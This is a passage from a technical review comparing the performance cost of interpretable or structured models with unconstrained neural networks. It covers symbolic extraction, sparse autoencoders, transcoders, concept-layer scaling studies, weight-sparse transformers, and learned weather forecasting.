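The causal predictor clearly does better only under the second kind of change, and only when that change is large. A new definition of the outcome can make both predictors fail. Butler and colleagues cite sepsis, whose official criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure. New measuring equipment can also make both fail, because it produces different data for the same patient.

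Causal knowledge may be more useful as a preference than as a strict limit. The method in *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new features. Under artificial changes that left the causal mechanisms intact, its performance fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods. It kept 91% to 95% of its original performance when moved from Californian data to data from Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 data to 2018 data. Nobody had checked that the mechanisms stayed the same in those cases, so this is better evidence of practical robustness than of the guarantee for unchanged mechanisms.

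Developers often can't tell in advance which kind of change to expect, but a few labelled examples from the new conditions can help them choose a predictor. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to choose reliably between two predictors is inversely proportional to the difference in their errors. In their example with two symptoms, the full predictor's error exceeds that of the best stable predictor by 0.83 when t is 3, but by only 0.02 when t is 1.3. Choosing reliably when t is 1.3 would therefore take roughly 40 times as many examples, although a wrong choice would add very little error.

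## Experiments that replace a trained network with an extracted structure

The causal predictors in those tests used features that researchers had picked before training. Researchers can also extract explicit structure after training. They train a network without constraints, search for a formula, a program or a set of readable features that describes what it learned, and then run that description in the network's place to measure how much accuracy drops.

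The performance lost by replacing a trained network with an extracted structure can differ from the performance lost by training under a constraint. An unconstrained network may learn a solution that is hard to describe even when an equally accurate one would have been easy to describe. The extraction method may also miss a description that exists. A large loss therefore doesn't show that a model built around the structure from the start would perform as badly. Concept layers distilled from a teacher fall between extraction and constrained training, because they learn from both the task's labels and the teacher's scores.

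### A formula that generalised better than its network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used graph networks, which represent a system as objects joined by links. For each linked pair, one small network computes a message, which is a list of numbers. The model adds up the messages that reach an object, and another small network turns the total into a prediction. This resembles Newtonian mechanics, where the sum of the forces on a body determines its acceleration.

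After training, Cranmer and colleagues used a search program to look for a short, accurate formula for each small network separately. If each network had a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once would mean considering 10^18 combinations, while separate searches would cover only two billion formulas. They then replaced the small networks with the formulas and refitted the constants to the data.

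In simulations with known force laws, extraction often recovered the correct law, but the successes relied on a mild constraint during training, a penalty that favoured compact messages. Without any restriction on the messages, the true forces explained at most 4% of the variation in them. With the penalty, the forces explained at least 97% for springs and gravity-like forces, though almost none for electric charges.

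In a harder test, Cranmer and colleagues predicted how much more matter than average surrounds a clump of dark matter, given the clumps nearby. The extracted formula adds up a contribution from each neighbour, based on its mass and distance, then adjusts the total for the clump's own mass. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by scientists. They then repeated the procedure without the 20% of clumps in the densest surroundings and obtained a formula of the same form.

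| Average error | Training data | Densest surroundings, not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

Replacing the network with a formula raised the error by 28% on the training data but lowered it by 37% on the unseen data. The improvement may arise because networks of this type usually extrapolate in straight lines, whereas a formula keeps its shape outside the range it was fitted to. The result comes from one simulation and one way of dividing its data into training and unseen sets.

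### Programs recovered from small networks

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks and used a method called MIPS to extract whole programs from them automatically. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries information forward in a set of numbers called the hidden state. MIPS looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly and rewrites its weights in a simpler equivalent form. It then clusters the hidden states and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers, which turns the network into a lookup table. Finally, it searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and writes them as Python.

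The hidden states of a network that adds two binary numbers formed four clusters, which encoded an output digit and a carry. The resulting program performs ordinary column addition. At each position, it adds the two digits and the carry, outputs 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is more than 1.

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks that their networks learned perfectly, so the programs matched the networks' accuracy on those 32. MIPS produced no correct program to replace the network on the other 30.

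Some of the 30 tasks that MIPS failed do have short programs. One was to report the largest number seen so far, which takes a line of code. GPT-4 Turbo, working only from examples of inputs and outputs, wrote correct programs for 11 of the 30. MIPS failed on some tasks because noise in the hidden states put a few wrong numbers in the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it. It failed on others because the network stored information as a continuous quantity, which MIPS can't represent.

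An extracted program may be correct but hard to read. For a network that adds the last five numbers, MIPS produced a program whose variables had starting values such as 198 and 483 and were combined in every step. After MIPS simplified the network's weights, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

### Programs that predict human and animal choices

Cognitive scientists have compared how well programs and networks predict which option a person or an animal will choose next. They fit both to the same records of choices and rewards, rather than extracting the programs from the networks. The comparison therefore shows how much accuracy would be lost by replacing a network with a program, but not whether the program describes how the network works.

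*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model to write and revise programs that model behavior. These programs outperformed the best hand-written models for three species. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier searches of this kind had not matched neural networks, and that a new system, DataDIVER, closed most of that gap. Across five datasets covering people, rats, flies and monkeys, DataDIVER's best-fitting programs and recurrent networks differed by an average of 0.05 percentage points in how well they predicted choices. The programs were significantly better on three datasets, by 0.14 to 1.0 points, and worse on the human one, by 0.9 points.

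But these programs were long and repetitive. On a measure of the effort a programmer would need to understand them, they scored about 13 times as high as the hand-written models. Kasenberg and colleagues then had the system simplify them, with three limits on how much accuracy it could give up. This cut the scores to 30%, 14% and 10% of the original, and the simpler programs fitted the data less well. The researchers could readily understand the simplest group but often couldn't fully understand the most complex. Almost all the programs still beat the hand-written models, so even the simplest remain useful. However, the programs whose accuracy was closest to that of the neural networks were also the hardest to understand.

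### Replacing one layer of a language model

For language models, researchers usually extract a dictionary of features with a sparse autoencoder, as in some of the concept bottlenecks described earlier. The autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activation (the list of numbers the layer outputs for a piece of text) as a weighted sum of a few features. Researchers then pass the rebuilt activation to the rest of the model in place of the original to see how much the dictionary misses.

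*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports this test on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features. The loss rose to that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This suggests a tenfold reduction in effective compute, but it isn't quite the compute-equivalent cost defined earlier, because nobody trained the modified model further to measure how much compute would make up the difference.

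On an older measure, the same dictionary scored 98.2%. That measure compares the rise in loss from using the dictionary with the rise from setting the activations to zero, which ruins the model. If the loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with zeros and 2.144 with the dictionary, the dictionary avoids 98.2% of the rise. But removing the remaining 0.144 might take a large amount of compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows.

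*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives more recent figures for nine open models. Replacing a single middle layer's activations raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by 8% to 21%. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Original loss | Increase with a standard autoencoder | Increase with the dominant direction restored |
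|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.96 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

If every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.2 nats (an assumed rate), a loss increase of 0.08 nats would be equivalent to training with about 40% of the compute, and an increase of 0.24 nats to training with about 6%. Larger dictionaries would probably raise the loss less, since these had only four times as many features as the activation has dimensions, but replacing more layers would probably raise it more.

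The last column of the table reflects a flaw that Delisle and Tan found in another common measure, the share of variance an autoencoder explains. In the middle layers they studied, a few extremely large values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction scores very well even if it reproduces everything else poorly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Letting the direction bypass the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards cut the extra loss by 44% for Qwen, but by 11% or less for the other eight models.

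### Replacement models in circuit tracing

Each layer of a language model contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token. Circuit tracing is meant to show how a prediction arises step by step, so it replaces the MLPs instead of only rebuilding their activations. The replacement is a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) used one to graph how features in an 18-layer language model influence one another.

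Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that replacing all of a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders preserves its most likely next token for only about 50% of prompts.

The graphs come from a local version that, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, is guaranteed to match the original model exactly on the prompt under study. It adds an error term at every layer and token to supply whatever the transcoder missed. These error terms are side channels in the sense used for concept bottlenecks. The local version also copies the original model's attention patterns, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word instead of another.

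*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a graph depends on these error terms for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. The paper's best transcoder left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. Its completeness score was 0.902, meaning that about 90% of the direct influence on a typical node came from something other than an error term. Its replacement score was 0.617, meaning that only about 62% of the influence running from the prompt to the prediction avoided error terms the whole way. The gap is expected if errors accumulate, since keeping 90% of the influence at each of five steps leaves 59%.

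Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features in the dictionary reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained 27% would require a dictionary about 76 times as large. This estimate is uncertain because they tested only a fourfold range of sizes, and a better training method could also change it.

Replacement works much better on narrow tasks. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens in prompts about agent memory. Results also depend on which parts researchers replace. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image model stayed close to its usual accuracy when transcoders replaced only late layers, but did worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

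### A causal graph of a language model's concepts

In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (June 2026), Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues extracted much smaller structures for three language models, in the form of causal graphs with a handful of named concepts. Each model first classified a set of texts and proposed concepts that distinguished its answers. It then scored every text on those concepts and rewrote texts to change one concept at a time. A causal discovery algorithm built a graph from the results by inferring arrows from patterns of dependence.

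If the graph is right, a node's parents (the concepts with arrows pointing to it) should predict it better than other sets of concepts do. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier. The table shows the range, across the three models, of how often the classifier predicted the language model's own answer.

| Task | Chance | From the parents | From other sets, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
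| Choose among three diseases | 33% | 63–67% | 56–61% |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | 50% | 80–84% | 75–78% |
| Choose the better of two replies | 50% | 64–83% | 62–78% |

The parents did better than the average of the other sets in every case, but usually by only a few points. That average was easy to beat because every competing set lacked at least one parent and some sets were very small. If the parents and the classifier replaced the language model, their answer would differ from the model's for 16% to 37% of texts.

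Even those figures may overstate how well the graph performs. Each concept's score records which answers the concept supports, according to the model, and not just whether the concept is present. A headache, for example, might count as evidence for both migraine and sinusitis. The scores therefore already contain part of the judgement that the graph is meant to explain. The test also measures only prediction from direct parents, so it doesn't show that changing a parent would change the answer or that longer chains of arrows are correct.

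### Where a short description exists

Extraction loses little performance when the task has a short description that the method can express. A force law or binary addition can be written in a few lines. Choices in simple reward tasks also seem to depend on few variables. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) found that networks with one to four units often predicted these choices better than classical cognitive models and as well as larger networks. The formula for dark matter was even more accurate than the original network outside the training data, probably because the network's extra detail fitted the training range rather than the underlying relation.

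Predicting arbitrary text is less likely to have a short description, because it involves a vast number of exceptions, like the bird plumage discussed earlier. Parts of the task may still be simple. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a model's computation, mostly in early layers, can reproduce the probabilities of its likeliest next tokens. This may partly explain why a replacement can often choose the same token as the original but still have a noticeably higher loss, which depends on the probability given to the actual next token.

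However, these experiments can't rule out that a short description of a language model exists. MIPS missed programs that take one line, and the tools for language models may also be missing simpler descriptions.

### The same outputs from a different mechanism

A structure can reproduce a network's outputs without working the way the network does. For example, a multiplication table and a program that adds repeatedly give the same products. The difference matters to anyone who uses the structure to predict how the network would behave in a new situation.

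MIPS is more likely than most methods to recover the network's mechanism, because it builds its programs from the network's hidden states. But Michaud and colleagues' proof that the addition program works for any binary numbers applies only to the program. The network might still fail on numbers longer than those in its tests.

Experiments with sparse autoencoders show more directly that good reconstruction doesn't establish which mechanism a model uses. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. In the five most affected models, on average, about 47 of the 50 features that seemed most important in one run had no match in another. Those features also gave little control over behaviour. In Pythia-1.4B, editing five of them never switched a verb between singular and plural as intended. When they excluded features aligned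 with the dominant direction and chose again, editing five features succeeded in 32% of cases.

Cross-layer transcoders can also place a computation in the wrong layer. Zhuo and colleagues found that the last layer of Qwen3 had fewer than one active transcoder feature per token on average, because features in earlier layers can write directly to the last layer's output. A graph might therefore show one direct step where the original model takes several.

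*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) treats a program's good fit to behaviour as support for a hypothesis about the mechanism, not proof. Kasenberg and colleagues went further by testing a prediction that nobody had built into the hand-written models. In their programs for human choices, a new reward replaces the remembered value of the chosen option, while the values of the other options drift towards the recent average. This implies that a high reward on the last turn should encourage people to repeat a choice, but high rewards on earlier turns should encourage them to switch. The researchers found this pattern when they reanalysed the human data.

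## Scaling studies of language models with built-in structure

Extracting structure from a finished language model noticeably reduces performance, but nobody trained that model to be easy to describe. Several groups have instead built structure into language models from the start of training. Their models are far smaller than the leading ones, so a developer needs to know both the current performance loss and how it changes with model size.

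### Fixed and growing penalties

Suppose a structured model always needs 1.3 times as much training compute as an ordinary model to reach the same loss. A developer can then match the ordinary model's loss by using 30% more compute, whatever the size of the model.

A penalty that grows with scale can start out smaller than a fixed one and end up much larger. Let C be the ordinary model's training compute, measured in multiples of a small test run. Suppose the ordinary model's loss is proportional to C^−0.06, a structured model's loss at the same compute is proportional to C^−0.05, and the two are equal in the test run. The structured model then needs compute of C^1.2 to match the ordinary model, which is C^0.2 times as much.

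| Compute used by the ordinary model | Cost with the fixed penalty | Cost with the growing penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the test run) | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 | 15.8 |

A developer who compared these two designs only in the test run would choose the one that costs almost 16 times as much at the largest scale.

The powers −0.06 and −0.05 are scaling exponents. Each time compute increases tenfold, the loss falls by 12.9% with an exponent of −0.06 and by 10.9% with an exponent of −0.05.

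Researchers estimate these exponents with a compute-matched sweep. They train models of several sizes with the same amount of compute, so the smaller models are trained on more text. The smallest models have too little capacity and the largest are trained on too little text, so the lowest loss is somewhere in between. Researchers repeat this for several compute budgets and plot the lowest loss at each budget on logarithmic scales. The slope of the line through those points is the exponent. Using the best size at each budget keeps the comparison fair if structured and ordinary models work best at different sizes.

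### A concept layer for language models

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues published a sweep of this kind for the concept layer that Guide Labs had developed. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a final matrix turns that list into a score for every possible next token. The concept layer sits just before the matrix and splits the hidden state into three parts:

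- a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 known concepts, which have names and descriptions
- a weighted sum of directions for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns for itself without names
- a residual, which is whatever the concepts leave out

The final step is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. In an invented example, the word "goal" scores 8, with 1 from the known concepts, 6 from the unknown concepts and 1 from the residual. The known concepts' share breaks down further into amounts for "football", "project planning" and so on.

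Training a layer like this requires a huge number of concept labels. Madsen and colleagues used language models to collect tags from millions of documents and merge them into the list of known concepts. They then trained an annotator that labelled more than a trillion tokens, passage by passage. The model itself learns to predict these labels as well as the text. Additional penalties push the unknown concepts to cover what the known ones miss, without repeating them. Training also drops the residual at random to reduce the model's reliance on it.

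The sweep covered two types of language model, each with and without the layer. An autoregressive model predicts the next token, while a diffusion model fills in tokens hidden during training. The main networks ranged from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. The table also gives each fitted loss floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

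| Model | Loss exponent | Fitted loss floor |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer shifts the exponents by a "small, fixed" amount for each type of model, and that the performance lost to interpretability does not grow with scale.

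### Is the offset small and fixed?

The exponents are steeper with the layer than without it. If the layer multiplied the required compute by the same factor at every scale, the exponents would be the same. Taken literally, they mean that the autoregressive model with concepts cuts its loss by 14.9% for every tenfold increase in compute, compared with 12.9% for the ordinary model, and would eventually overtake it.

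A more likely explanation is that the concept library is far too large for the smallest models. It has the same number of concepts at every model size, so the layer is larger than the rest of the network in the smallest models but not in the large ones. By the paper's formula for training compute, the layer uses about two thirds of the compute per token at the smallest size and about 4% at 5 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this overhead raises the small models' losses and makes the curve look steeper.

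The overhead should become negligible in very large models. But the sweep measures only the combined effect of the overhead and any other sources of performance loss, so a shrinking overhead can hide one that grows, such as a limit on what the network can learn while its hidden state has to match the concepts.

The study by Madsen and colleagues also covers a narrow range of compute. Its four budgets span a factor of 17 for the ordinary models and 31 for the models with concepts, although the paper describes three orders of magnitude. Each exponent is the slope of a line through four points. The two groups have different budgets because the layer made results unreliable at the lowest budget.

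The loss floors are another reason for caution. Adding the layer lowers the fitted floor by about 0.7 nats for both types of model, but a floor should reflect how unpredictable the text is, which the layer can't change. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the data probably don't determine the floors well. The autoregressive comparison is cleaner because researchers can calculate that model's loss exactly. For the diffusion models without the layer, four ways of estimating the loss gave exponents from −0.039 to −0.071 on the same checkpoints.

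### Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues then tested their fits on Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model with the concept layer, trained with about 250 times the largest compute budget in the sweep. Its actual loss was 2.72. A fit that included a loss floor predicted 2.61, while a straight line on logarithmic scales predicted 2.25.

Predicting the loss to within 0.11 nats over such a distance is useful for planning a training run. But a loss increase of 0.11 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 10%, and is similar to the increase from replacing one layer of a finished model with a sparse autoencoder. An error of that size could hide a penalty that a developer would care about. Some of the error may have nothing to do with the layer, because Steerling-8B was trained on a broader mixture of text than the models in the sweep and with a different schedule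 for hiding tokens.

The prediction also tests only whether models with the layer scale predictably. Measuring the layer's performance penalty at this size would require an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data with the same compute but without the layer. Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling-8B with other developers' models.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, roughly a tenth lower than the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. It scored 3.4 points more than Llama 2 7B and 15.7 points less than OLMo 2 7B. The gap was larger after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five similar models averaged 45.4%.

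These results show that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but they don't isolate the layer's effect, because the other models also differ in data and training method. Steerling-8B's training history shows how much these differences matter. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter during the second half of the main training run, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to hiding too many tokens. After they trained it on another 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code and fewer hidden tokens, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 14.0% to 44.4%.

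### How much of the prediction uses named concepts

The residual makes the small offset less surprising. It is what research on image models calls a side channel, and it is defined as the hidden state minus the two concept parts, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. Outside training, the final matrix therefore receives everything it would have received without the layer. The extra penalties and the random dropping of the residual during training still influence what the network learns.

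Madsen and colleagues measure how much each prediction depends on concepts by comparing the absolute sizes of the contributions. In Steerling-8B, known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6%, and the residual accounts for the other 12.4%. The concepts' share rose to 89.3% after instruction training. Because this measure combines known and unknown concepts, it doesn't show how much the known ones contribute. In the example with "goal", the concepts' share would be 7/8, or 87.5%, even though the known concepts supplied only an eighth of the score.

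The size of a contribution is also an imperfect guide to its importance, because a small residual can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher. Madsen and colleagues tested the residual's importance more directly by training a model with about 1.5 billion parameters and no residual. Its loss was clearly worse throughout training. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible of four endings to a passage, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with the residual. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated almost half of the model's advantage over guessing.

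That experiment comes closer to measuring how much explicit structure reduces performance, but its model could still use more than 100,000 unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual partly because they didn't know how the performance penalty would change at larger scale. Their scaling result therefore applies to a layer with this side channel. The penalty for predicting text from named concepts alone could be much larger and could grow with scale.

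The names of Steerling-8B's known concepts fit reasonably well. A language model rated how closely each name matched the tokens the concept promotes, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. These ratings don't rule out leakage, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly in image models.

An exact breakdown of the score did not guarantee control either. When Madsen and colleagues tried to push the pretrained model towards chosen concepts, the method failed for some of the less common ones. Roughly a third never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions to the hidden state. Short phases of training on such edits helped, and in a separate test this training left benchmark scores almost unchanged. Making the concepts easier to control therefore required extra training, which may reduce performance only slightly.

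### Setting most of the weights to zero

Other designs constrain the computation inside the network instead of describing its final hidden state. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to follow.

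They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, freezing every other part of the network at its average value. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on the training text. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which is good evidence that the model was using it.

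One circuit determines whether the model closes a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the position where the model must close the quotation. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

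Gao and colleagues estimate that their readable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Some of the extra compute might be avoidable, because many neurons stop working during training and current hardware handles scattered weights poorly.

Their estimate doesn't show whether the penalty is fixed or growing. When they made the models larger but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, the loss fell and the circuits got smaller. But they had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

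Small circuits for selected tasks also leave much of the model unexplained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) removed single weights and used a language model to describe where in the text each one mattered. A description counted as reliable if, on new text, it covered at least 75% of the weight's effect while applying to no more than half of all positions. In two sparse models, 15.0% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights had a reliable description, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the non-zero weights had no short description that passed.

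Sparse models may also help explain ordinary ones, which would avoid the inefficiency of deploying a sparse model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with simple functions translating between their internal activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. With this approach, however, the ordinary model's predictions don't have to pass through the readable structure. The experiment covered only one other task, also simple, and the effect was weaker there.

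### The ParityTransformer

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) tests a less severe constraint on models about the size of GPT-2. Its ParityTransformer has a bottleneck before the MLP in every layer. The bottleneck represents the activation using a few features from a very large dictionary, and the MLP receives only what those features encode. A sparse autoencoder does something similar, but only after the model has been trained, whereas the ParityTransformer is trained with the bottleneck in place.

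The ParityTransformer computes each feature's direction as needed, because storing and reading a large dictionary for every layer would be too slow. Most directions are lists of plus and minus signs. To find one sign, the program writes the feature's number in binary and counts the 1s among a preset selection of its digits. An even count gives a plus and an odd count gives a minus. For example, feature 13 is 1101 in binary. If the selection is the first and fourth digits, both are 1, so the count is even and the sign is plus. Mack and colleagues choose the selections so that different features have nearly perpendicular directions, which limits interference between them. The program also searches the dictionary in stages to avoid scoring every feature for every token.

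They trained ordinary models of the same size until their loss was within 1% of the ParityTransformer's. The table shows the version that searches in two stages. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| | 205 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the ordinary model | 2.13 billion tokens | 3.0 billion tokens |
| Text for the ParityTransformer | 20 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
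| Loss of the ordinary model | 3.135 | 2.828 |
| Loss of the ParityTransformer | 3.158 | 2.808 |
| Ratio of text | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of time per token | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Combined ratio | about 14 | about 8 |

Mack and colleagues estimate that the total resources needed at 1.3 billion parameters are 8 to 14 times those of an ordinary model. In the table, the penalty appears to shrink with size. The small differences in loss also point that way, because the ParityTransformer's loss was slightly higher than the ordinary model's at the smaller size and slightly lower at the larger one.

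However, the two comparisons stopped at different stages of training. The smaller ordinary model had seen about ten tokens per parameter, and the larger one only about two. The ratio might be higher for a large model with a normal amount of training. Two sizes are also too few to estimate an exponent.

In three tests, Mack and colleagues needed to edit fewer features to change a prediction with the ParityTransformer than with sparse autoencoders on ordinary models. But its features were harder for language models to describe, scoring 0.80 on a standard test of automatic descriptions, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two types of sparse autoencoder. The bottleneck covers only the MLPs, and attention still uses the ordinary activations, because a bottleneck there gave a similar loss but features that were harder to interpret.

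Across these designs, the performance penalty seems to grow with the amount of computation that has to fit the structure. It is apparently small for a concept layer that passes on the whole hidden state, about tenfold when every MLP has to read sparse features, and at least a hundredfold when almost all the weights must be zero. This pattern is rough because the models differ in size, data and training, but it suggests that the result for Steerling-8B would not carry over to a stricter design.

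### What the structure describes

None of these structures is a causal model of the world, but their parts can be causes within the network, because editing one changes the output. Madsen and colleagues define interpretability in these terms, requiring the breakdown to predict how an edit will change a token's score. They explicitly don't claim to make the whole network understandable. Mack and colleagues likewise designed their features around what the network computes with, and left experiments to determine whether those features match real properties of the text.

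If Steerling-8B is writing about lung cancer and its concept layer attributes some of the words to a "smoking" concept, suppressing that concept makes words about smoking less likely. It doesn't estimate how many people would develop cancer if fewer smoked. That estimate requires a structural causal model, but the concept layer has no equations linking concepts to one another. Each concept only contributes directly to each token, the same flat pattern that De Felice and colleagues criticised in image models.

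The language model may well have learned that smoking causes cancer, and it can write that when asked. But that knowledge is in the main network's weights, and the layer doesn't display it as a claim that a person could check or correct.

Another circuit that Gao and colleagues found shows that a network's rule can differ from the correct one. To close a list in Python, a program has to count how many brackets are still open. The circuit instead averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers could predict this error from the circuit only because they already knew Python's rule.

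## What deployed forecasting, driving and proof systems show

Weather forecasting, self-driving cars and mathematical proof offer a different kind of evidence from experiments with models such as Steerling-8B. In each field, mistakes have real consequences, and the structured baselines are strong because engineers built structured systems long before neural networks could compete. But observers can't control the data, sensors, money or engineering behind either kind of system, so they can't attribute a difference in performance to the structure alone.

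### Physical equations and learned forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), a program that divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture move from one moment to the next. Its equations are readable, represent real causes and produce the whole forecast, although the program uses approximate formulas for processes smaller than a grid cell, such as individual clouds.

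In February 2025, ECMWF began running a neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside the IFS. The network takes the state of the atmosphere and outputs its state a few hours later, then repeats this on its own output. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS beat physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. The energy figure covers only making a forecast, not training the network or producing its training data.

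An ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed in July 2025. It produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes. Lang and Magnusson compare it with the IFS ensemble in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

| Forecast | Which ensemble did better |
|---|---|
| Most conditions above the surface | Learned, by up to 25% |
| Temperature 2 metres above the ground | Learned |
| Daily rainfall | Learned, in the first half of the forecast period |
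| Wind speed 10 metres above the ground | Physics |
| Temperature at a pressure of 100 hPa (about 16 km up) | Physics |
| Extreme rain in the Alps, April 2025 | Physics, though both forecast too little |
| Heatwave in France, April 2025 | Learned |

The end-to-end network is therefore more accurate on most measures, even compared with a structured system that ECMWF has refined for decades. Some of the exceptions may have little to do with structure. Lang and Magnusson suggest that AIFS ENS underestimated the Alpine rain partly because its grid points are about 30 km apart, compared with about 9 km for the IFS. Physical equations would make other errors less likely, such as small amounts of spurious rain in deserts.

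The learned system now covers the sea as well. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* reports 2026 results in which the learned system's error in medium-range wave height is about 10% lower than that of ECMWF's operational wave model. It can therefore forecast waves about a day further ahead with the same accuracy. ECMWF still runs and upgrades both systems.

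### Record-breaking heat

A team led by Zhang found in 2026 that learned models underestimated how often heat records would occur and how extreme they would be. One might expect this weakness, because record heat lies outside a model's training data while the laws of physics still apply. But Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that much of it comes from comparing two different kinds of forecast.

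Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 34°C or 40°C, and the record is 38°C. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, 37°C, and is always off by 3 degrees, for a mean squared error of 9. A single run of a perfect physics model from slightly uncertain starting conditions gives either 34°C or 40°C. If its result is independent of the actual outcome, it is right half the time and off by 6 degrees the other half, for a mean squared error of 18. The network's mean squared error is half the physics model's, but it never predicts a record high, which the physics model does half the time.

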